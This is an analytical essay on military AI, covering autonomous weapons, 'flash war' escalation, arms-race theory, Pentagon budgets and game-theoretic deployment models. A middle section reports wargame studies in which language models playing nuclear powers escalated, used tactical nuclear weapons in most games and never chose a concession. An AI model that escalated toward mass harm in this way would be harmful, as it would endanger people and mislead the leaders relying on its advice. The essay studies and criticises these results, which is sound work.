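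American officers believe that rivals are moving toward autonomous weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped run the US Army's Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. Such a weapon would be dangerous to approach, but an army wouldn't necessarily need the same weapon to defeat it. The same objection applies to the doctrine's sentence, because an adversary's speed creates a need for faster defence, which may or may not require a "completely autonomous" system.

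Requiring a person to approve each attack is hardest in missile defence. On 19 May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do and partly because of lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief quotes his example from Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He hoped that a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it separated into decoys and several munitions. After that, there would be many more possible targets to intercept.

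A person would get only a fraction of the 90 seconds, though the window is longer than the 50 seconds at the airbase. If, for illustration, sensors took 30 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needed 50 seconds to arrive, 10 would remain. A president could authorise interceptions in advance during a crisis, which again moves the human decision earlier. Mistakes would be worse than at the airbase, where guns that fire by mistake inside a closed zone hit something over their own side's territory. This interceptor might destroy a satellite launcher or a test missile over China. Michael himself told the senators that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them.

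### When two fast systems meet

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", an extreme form of inadvertent escalation in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene.

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. American share prices plunged within minutes, with the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points on the day, then recovered most of the loss that afternoon. US regulators later found that one investment firm's automated program had started selling an enormous number of futures contracts into a volatile market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, and prices fell further as other buyers withdrew. Many of these programs were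 working roughly as designed.

Weapons could interact in a similar way, as with the two navies whose uncrewed boats return fire. Suppose each boat answers an attack with k times the force its sensors detect. After ten replies, the force has been multiplied by k to the tenth power. If k is 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the first attack, while at 0.8 it is about a tenth as strong and the exchange dies out. Sensor errors can have the same effect as a higher k. If a boat is programmed to match the other's fire but counts 15 shots when the other fired 10, it fires 15 back and escalates the exchange.

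In this simple model, speed affects whether anyone can stop the exchange, but not whether it grows. Ten replies at two seconds each take 20 seconds. If an officer spends five minutes on each reply, the same exchange takes 50 minutes, which is long enough for one government to telephone the other.

The comparison with markets is too reassuring in one respect, because war has no authority that can halt the fighting, as Scharre himself points out. An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. The crash began to reverse after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the main futures contract for five seconds. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

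In another respect, the comparison with automated trading is too alarming. Trading programs only need to send messages, and arbitrage links the price of one share to thousands of others within milliseconds. Boats have to move into range, and they run out of ammunition. A fight in one strait doesn't launch the rest of the fleet unless somebody has connected the two. Cyber operations are more like trading, since code can cross the world at once and copy itself.

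Governments can also decide to treat an incident as an accident. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Pakistani officials had time to consider what had happened, whereas an automatic system programmed to respond to every missile might have fired back. The episode suggests that human delay is useful and that one stray missile need not start a war.

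Even people who keep the final decision may not have enough time to think. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could speed up escalation by flooding leaders with information in a crisis and amplifying the blind spots of human judgment. If so, two governments could stumble into something like a flash war even with a person approving every move. The faster side gains an advantage, but both sides bear this danger, so neither has much reason to slow down alone.

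### Crisis simulations with language models

Nobody can test a flash war on real fleets, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded whether the models escalate. These experiments show how some models act when nobody overrules them, but they don't measure reaction time because the models take turns.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models, including earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly because others built on it.

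The best-known successor is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

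At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Models threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent of games, and three games reached full strategic war. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from King's College London, applies the 95 percent figure to threats, but Payne gives the same figure for actual tactical use. The models had eight ways to make concessions and never chose one. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

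The 95 percent figure is for whole games, and each game contains many decisions. Two players make about 31 choices over an average game of nearly 16 turns. If each choice had only a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, about 96 percent of games would contain at least one strike. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a model can avoid nuclear weapons on most turns and still use them in almost every game. Any delegated weapon that makes enough decisions can likewise avoid a harmful action most of the time and still be almost certain to take it at some point.

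GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. The deadline was a last turn, after which the loser had no chance to recover, and it didn't give the models fewer seconds to think. GPT-5.2 therefore behaved like a leader who believes the last chance is about to pass, which is a different situation from that of a gunner with 50 seconds. Payne also warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of one from the other.

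The outcome also varied with the pairing. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. One game per pairing is weak evidence, but the results fit the example of the boats, where the exchange escalates or stops depending on how each side replies.

Payne's rules pushed the results toward escalation. To imitate the confusion of war, he made some actions go wrong by accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents only ever made an action more aggressive. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three steps up the escalation ladder. These jumps happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level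 in both, as Payne acknowledges, and only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately. Real accidents can escalate a crisis, so the rule has some basis, but its effects aren't evidence of what the models prefer.

Later experiments with other designs produced very different rates. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The cause remains uncertain because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. Their result suggests that a commander's orders to a system may matter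 as much as which model it uses.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models make a single decision in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate. In one version, the model's side was winning anyway. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 launched in all of its 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet's rate fell to zero when the same prompt was in Japanese. Because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won, the absolute rates are a poor guide to any real crisis. Even so, the advice a commander gets about a nuclear strike shouldn't depend on the language of the question.

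The largest of these tests found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. On questions about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. Each question was separate, and no opponent responded to the model's choice. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, so a military could learn little from a single test about what such a system will recommend next.

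Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, think many readers have misunderstood what simulations of this kind can show. They argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that wargames are a way to study human judgment under pressure, so games between models provide evidence about models and hardly any about crises that people run. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the models learn little about backing down from the texts used to train them. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed.

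Their objection is a strong reason not to read the 95 percent as a forecast of war. No government in these studies gave a model control of its arsenal, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen and colleagues point out that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide. In Payne's games the models never chose a concession, so a leader with a few minutes to act might be working from a model-drafted list of options that doesn't include one.

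## What an arms race is, and whether one in military AI is under way

Speed is an advantage only over a particular enemy, so the second premise of the arms-race reply is that rivals are fielding military AI, or that the state believes they are. Officials and journalists often call this an AI arms race, but they use the phrase for several different things, only some of which would pressure a government to deploy a weapon it distrusts.

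An arms race is a build-up in which each rival arms faster than it otherwise would because of what the other does or is thought to do. It is hard to know what a state would otherwise have done, because every armed force replaces old equipment. If two air forces replace their forty-year-old jets in the same decade, each might have bought the same new jets even if the other had never existed.

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a test in 1979 that relies mainly on budgets, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied it to AI. Wallace took the normal growth of military spending to be 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. Spending doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 percent growth, and in about three years at 25 percent. Spending must grow abnormally fast in both states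 at once, and the states must be roughly comparable in strength and have closely interdependent defence policies. The growth must also result from the military competition itself, so a rise in naval spending doesn't count if the government ordered frigates to keep a shipyard open.

American and Chinese companies compete to build better language models, but most of the money they spend goes into products for civilian customers. This commercial rivalry can still change the military balance. Scharre points out that output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 while Russia's grew by only 7 percent, and that industrial wealth later became military power. Commercial models also end up in military software, as Claude did in Maven. An army may therefore become more capable because companies are competing, even if its government has not armed in response to a rival.

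### The security dilemma and uncountable software

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own defence unintentionally make others less secure, so they arm too. Suppose one country surrounds its airbases with automatic guns because it fears a drone attack. Its neighbour, which relied on the threat of such an attack to deter invasion, now feels exposed and buys a larger drone swarm. The first country responds by buying more guns.

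Making a rival less secure can benefit a state, since a frightened rival may be easier to deter. Scharre takes this point from the political scientist Charles Glaser. But the rival's response can do harm by leaving both sides poorer and no safer, or by making war worse. Germany, for example, developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered as a result, and neither side gained much.

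The dilemma is milder when each side can see what the other has. Satellites can count ships in a harbour or missile silos in a field, but they cannot see the software that matters in military AI. A country might have 10,000 drones that attack only targets an operator has picked. A foreign analyst can count the airframes, but an update that no satellite could see might let all of them choose their own targets overnight. A cautious rival will plan as if they all can. A country that has kept its operators in charge cannot easily prove it, because opening the code to inspection would also show an enemy how to beat the drones.

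Intelligence services have to rely on what they can observe. *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, describes American, Chinese and Russian operatives watching one another's factory lines, parades and arms deals. These reveal more about military hardware than about how autonomous it is.

Fear of falling behind can lead states to adopt poor systems. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre treats this as a clear case of the security dilemma, in which each state automates more to keep up and people on both sides lose control of the fighting.

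### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, wrote down a simple mathematical model of arms races between the world wars. Let x be one state's level of arms and y its rival's. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a state's arms grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, ax is the drag from cost and fatigue, which grows with the size of the arsenal, and g is whatever pushes the state to arm regardless of what the rival owns, such as an old grievance. (Richardson let the two states have different values of k, a and g. Equal values keep the arithmetic short.)

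Arms stop growing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at x = y = g / (a − k), provided k is smaller than a. With a = g = 1 and k = 0.8, each state settles at 1 / 0.2 = 5. If neither reacted to the other, k would be zero and each would settle at 1. So four of each state's five units exist only because of the rivalry. The definition of an arms race depends on this quantity, but real budgets don't show it.

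A state can react only to what it believes its rival has. If it overestimates the rival by 25 percent, it responds to 1.25y, and its effective k rises from 0.8 to 1. When both states make the same error, small mistakes matter a great deal:

| Each side overestimates the other by | Effective k | Arms level at which each settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 |
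| 25% | 1.00 | No equilibrium |

At 25 percent the reaction cancels the drag, and each state adds one unit per period forever. Above 25 percent the growth speeds up.

If instead only one state makes the 25 percent error, arms still settle, at 10 for the mistaken state and 9 for its rival. The rival nearly doubles its arsenal despite having perfect intelligence, because it is responding to real weapons, even though the other state built them because of an error.

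Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. Real governments look ahead, negotiate, run out of money and often counter a weapon with a different one, as when they may use jammers against a swarm of drones. The model also measures the quantity of arms but not their reliability, so five units of reliable missiles count the same as five units that sometimes hit their own side. It helps with the second premise by showing how a belief about a rival can drive a build-up, but it doesn't predict whether the build-up will consist of risky systems.

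### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American estimates of Soviet bomber strength in the 1950s were off by far more than 25 percent. In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new Bison long-range bomber at an air display in Moscow. According to the usual account, ten bombers flew past, circled back out of sight and returned with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts projected several hundred Soviet long-range bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union began that summer and revealed far fewer bombers than the projections implied.

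The missile gap, which Pinker blames for the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, followed almost at once. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Some American estimates projected 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, US intelligence had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

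The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who settled on that number, said in a 1967 speech that his country would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had overtaken the American total.

Mistaken intelligence was not the only cause of the missile buildup. The Air Force wanted even more missiles than it got, and the supposed missile gap was useful to politicians and manufacturers. Correcting the error did not undo its effects, whereas in Richardson's model arms fall back once the overestimate disappears. The error could be corrected because analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs, but nobody has an equivalent way to count how many drones can pick their own targets.

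### The case that there was no AI arms race

Scharre argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong phrase. His first reason was that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine, not a weapon, and that countries adopt it for many purposes at once. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, still makes this objection. "We don't talk about an electricity arms race," he told the New York Times in 2026.

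Scharre's second reason was that spending fell far short, although he accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and entangled policies. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI-related research in the 2020 US defence budget, roughly 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre admitted that such estimates are crude because AI spending is hard to separate from other defence spending.

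The first reason is sound but limited. Electricity didn't start an arms race, but electrically powered gun turrets were part of one, and autonomous drones are weapons whatever one calls the software inside them. The spending argument also has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns growth and 0.7 percent is a share of the budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in a single year, the whole defence budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent, so no AI build-up at that scale could have passed the test. A military could also race without increasing its budget, by cancelling tanks to buy drones.

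Scharre rejected the arms-race label but still worried that *belief* in a race would lead armed forces to skip tests and field accident-prone systems. He gave the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, as an example of the harm haste can do. The programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No foreign rival was about to field a similar aircraft, however, so the case also shows that armed forces can rush a risky machine for reasons unrelated to an arms race.

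### The spending test in 2026

The spending figures have changed since 2021. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 would have raised the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers, from $225 million to about $55 billion. That would have been nearly 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested in total. The increase alone equals about 5 percent of the previous year's defence spending, which is as much as Wallace expected a whole military budget to grow in a normal year.

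The 240-fold rise overstates the change. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* describes the $55 billion as a broad category covering procurement, research, training and upkeep across the services, so part of the jump comes from putting many programmes under one heading. In spring 2026, the New York Times put the Pentagon's latest request for autonomous systems at more than $13 billion. The $55 billion request is about four times that. It also covers drones in general, including many that a person steers, and nobody has published a figure for weapons that select their own targets.

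Congress has so far offered only a small part of the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration sought $53.6 billion for drones through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. None of the congressional spending bills counted on that money, and Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) lists the group's $54.6 billion first among the resulting losses. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated". In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an "additional" $3 billion. Its *Defense, 2027* does not make clear whether this comes on top of the ordinary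 request.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that any smaller version would have to cover the budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. In mid-November the Senate bill was still a committee proposal, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Democrats had just won both chambers for the Congress that meets in January 2027. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on stopgap funding.

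The Pentagon's request exceeds Wallace's threshold by a wide margin, but the budget it is likely to get falls below it. The full request of roughly $1.5 trillion for national defence was more than 40 percent above the previous year's total. Without reconciliation, it falls to about $1.15 trillion, only around 7 or 8 percent above the previous year before inflation. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion, which would mean no growth. The comparison is rough, because the previous year's total included about $150 billion of one-off reconciliation money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that even the record sum in the Senate bill is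 3.22 percent of the American economy, below the Cold War average.

China announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate and slower than his arms-race rate, although many outside analysts think the official budget leaves out a good deal of military spending.

Spending on autonomous weapons alone looks much more like a race. Even the House committee's $1 billion is more than four times what the group had in 2026. But spending on every new kind of weapon starts from almost nothing, so if growth in a single budget line were the test, any successful new weapon would count as an arms race. To distinguish a race from the ordinary adoption of a new technology, one has to look at why governments are buying it.

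Some of the reasons appear in the plans for Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will run it with "service-like authorities", roughly the kind of control over equipment and personnel that the Army or Navy has. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will show which systems deserve rapid expansion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for naming the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

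Hegseth justified the command mostly by pointing to Ukraine. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), he said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt". Officials defending the budget request also cited attacks by cheap Iranian drones, which American and allied forces were shooting down with far more expensive interceptors. A country might reasonably draw both lessons even if no rival were racing against it. The command could still speed up an arms race, because its purpose is to shorten the time between an idea and a fielded weapon, and a test based on spending would barely detect this.

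### From a parade in Beijing to a factory in Ohio

One recent case comes close to showing a government speeding up because of a rival. At a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed drones designed to fly autonomously into battle beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials then concluded that the American programme for such drones lagged behind China's, according to three unnamed US defence and intelligence officials who spoke to the New York Times. US officials pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described the early start as part of the effort to close the gap.

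This case has every step the definition requires: a display, a judgment about it, pressure, and arms that arrive sooner than planned. The measurable effect is a start three months earlier than planned. Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and the Air Force had chosen the company to develop a drone of this type in 2024, so most of the programme would have existed anyway. A company competing for a large production contract also has its own reasons to finish early, and only an unnamed official connects the earlier start with China.

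The parade could show that China had the airframes, but not how well their software worked in flight or combat. American analysts were judging a gap in autonomy from the aircraft's appearance, much as their predecessors had judged Soviet production from a flypast. They may still have been right, since China had flown 67 drones in unison at an air show as early as 2016, and it makes small drones on a scale that the United States can't match.

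It is also unclear who started. American companies were test-flying drones meant to accompany fighters years before the parade, so China's models may have been a response. A full cycle would require China to react to the factory in Ohio, and there is no public evidence yet that it has. The case also concerns drones that fly themselves, not drones that decide whom to attack.

### China, Russia and other people's wars

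Chinese government documents suggest that the fear is mutual. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that AI and other new technologies were spreading quickly through the world's armed forces and that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. It also accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority through technical innovation. The white paper shows the government citing American technology as a reason for its own modernisation, but it is weak evidence of what China has built, because it is partly a message to foreigners. Xi said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, while China's embassy in Washington calls for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

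In 2014, Russian planners set a goal of making 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. Four years later, the Russian military tested an armed uncrewed vehicle in Syria, but the vehicle lost its signal and missed targets. An American planner who took the 2014 goal as a forecast would have made the same kind of mistake as the analysts of the missile gap.

The war in Ukraine has since given Russia and several of its partners far better information about what works. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether other wars could matter nearly as much for catastrophic risk as wars between great powers. One possibility they examine is that a smaller war serves as a testing ground, the results spread, and rivals elsewhere feel they have to match what they saw, which feeds an arms race. They describe a network in which China, Russia,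 Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and components. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory.

Kempkey and her co-authors consider it almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that they intensify arms-race dynamics. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more probable, because cheap drones have inflicted very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and technology that favours defenders tends to ease rivalries. They also grant that much of today's investment may be parallel modernisation that owes little to any particular demonstration. They judge the direction of these effects qualitatively and do not estimate their size.

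Kempkey and colleagues are most cautious about the link to loss of control over AI. A war might lead a government to deploy a poorly aligned system sooner, but they think this depends on how much safety measures reduce speed and capability, and on whether armies under pressure stop preferring weapons that behave predictably.

The most direct claims that rivals are fielding the risky kind of system come from American officials. Two of them told the New York Times that China is developing software that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input, and that Russia is building Lancet drones that can circle overhead and pick their own targets. Both claims are plausible, but the officials were anonymous, and the Pentagon was seeking a record budget at the time.

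American officials can feel pressure to hurry even when they think the United States is ahead. In May 2026, several months after the Pentagon had concluded that it was behind in combat drones, Undersecretary Emil Michael told senators that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in AI. According to The Cipher Brief, he concluded that the country had to stay ahead and might be able to extend its lead.

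## How competition changes the risk a state will accept

The arms-race reply depends on how much extra danger a government will accept to keep up with a rival. Its third premise is that making a system safer takes time or reduces performance, and its fourth is that leaders fear falling behind more than they fear the risk. A small game with two states shows what both premises require.

### A game with two states

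Suppose two rival states each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to deploy a new autonomous weapon. Each deployment has a probability p of causing a disaster, such as an accidental clash at sea that kills thousands of people. A disaster causes each state a loss of L, whichever one deployed the weapon. A state that deploys alone gains an advantage worth B, while its rival loses D because it now faces a better-armed enemy. If both deploy, neither gains an advantage, but each deployment can still cause a disaster.

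On average, one state can expect these results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −D − pL |
| **Deploy** | B − pL | −2pL |

The bottom right cell contains 2pL because either state's weapon might cause a disaster. If the rival holds back, deploying is better when B − pL is greater than 0. If the rival deploys, deploying is better when −2pL is greater than −D − pL. These conditions simplify to:

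deploy against a rival that holds back if B > pL

deploy against a rival that deploys if D > pL

Each deployment does 2pL of harm, split equally between the two states, but the government that orders it counts only its own half. It also ignores the danger from the rival's weapon, because it faces that danger whether or not it deploys its own. If a government learned that its rival's drones were very unreliable, it would have good reason to worry, but in this game it would have no new reason to hold back its own drones.

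Suppose a state would lose 100 units in a disaster caused by its own weapon and 20 by going without the weapon when its rival deploys one, and would gain 8 by deploying when its rival does not. If the state is certain that its rival will hold back, it deploys only if the chance of disaster is below 8 percent. If it is certain that its rival will deploy, it accepts any risk up to 20 percent. Competition therefore raises the acceptable risk to two and a half times its former level, even though the weapon is equally dangerous in both cases.

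The fourth premise of the arms-race reply is true in this game when D, the harm of falling behind, is greater than pL, the probability of a disaster times its harm. So leaders can believe a disaster would be five times as bad as falling behind and still deploy, if they think its probability is below one in five.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and restraint

Small changes in the numbers produce very different outcomes. L is 100 and D is 20 throughout the next table.

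| One state's expected result | p = 0.1, B = 15 | p = 0.1, B = 8 | p = 0.3, B = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys alone | 5 | −2 | −15 |
| It holds back alone | −30 | −30 | −50 |
| Both deploy | −20 | −20 | −60 |
| Stable outcome | Both deploy | Either both deploy or both hold back | Both hold back |

With p = 0.1 and B = 15, a state does better by deploying whether or not its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −20 instead of −30 if the rival deploys. Both therefore deploy and each expects to lose 20, although both would have had 0 if neither had deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Leaders can reach this outcome without being reckless or misinformed. Warning them that the weapon is dangerous won't change their minds, because they have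 already taken the danger into account.

With B = 8, a state no longer gains by deploying against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint is now stable. Mutual deployment is also stable. The game has become a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may each chase a hare if they doubt the others.

The outcome of the stag hunt depends on trust. If r is the probability that the rival will deploy, a state does better by deploying when:

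r × D + (1 − r) × B > pL

With these numbers, a state will deploy if 20r + 8(1 − r) exceeds 10, which happens when r is above 1/6. So a government that is 80 percent sure of its rival's restraint will deploy anyway. American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong by a far larger margin than this. The rival may be making the same calculation, and may have heard that the first government is nervous. A more dangerous weapon makes restraint easier to sustain. If p were 0.15, a state would deploy only if it thought the rival more than 58 percent likely to do so.

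In a stag hunt, two governments that can convince each other of their restraint have no reason to break their word. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by cheating, so they also need penalties or some other change in the payoffs.

An analyst can easily model competition between states as a particular game without defending the payoffs that define it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents a contest over lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, as in a security dilemma.

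With p = 0.3, a state does best by not deploying, whatever its rival does. Deployment adds an expected loss of 30 from disasters and prevents a loss of at most 20. The arms-race reply therefore fails for this weapon, even though the states are as hostile as before, and the non-deployment claim is correct.

### Disasters that restraint may not prevent

Restraint at p = 0.3 depends on the game's assumption that each weapon can fail separately, so a state that holds back removes one of the two dangers. Sometimes holding back might reduce the danger by less than that.

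*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a race in which the first deployment decides the outcome. If the state waits, its rival will deploy, and a failure of either system would ruin both states. Let B be the benefit of going first, D the loss from letting the rival go first, p the probability of failure, and L the loss from a failure. Going first is worth B − pL and waiting is worth −D − pL. The difference is B + D, so the loss from a failure doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. With p = 0.3, B = 15, D = 20 and L = 100, a state expects −15 from going first and −50 from waiting.

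Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which rivals deploy even though they expect a loss. This region widens as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster makes deployment less attractive without making it safer to wait. Tan mainly has AGI in mind but names autonomous weapons as another plausible case. Most autonomous weapons fit the assumptions poorly, since the first drone swarm would not end the competition and each side's drones would malfunction separately. A weapon that could disarm a rival in a single strike would fit much better.

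Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to race before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, much as it does in the two-state game when pL exceeds B. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differ on whether a state's own restraint can still affect what happens.

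Some disasters can happen only if both sides deploy the weapons, as with the two navies whose uncrewed boats return fire. A state that deployed such boats alone would run no such risk. With p = 0.3, B = 15 and D = 20, a state gains 15 by deploying alone, loses 20 by holding back alone, and loses 30 if both deploy. Each government would like to be the only one with the boats, but would rather hold back than join a rival that already has them. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Each government therefore has a reason to deploy early and make clear that it will not back down, even though the same risk led to mutual restraint when each weapon could fail by itself.

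### What safety costs

We have assumed so far that each state has only one version of the weapon. In practice, a state can usually choose a safer version that is slower, weaker or later to arrive. The safety-performance trade-off is the extent to which making a system safer reduces its speed or capability or delays its fielding.

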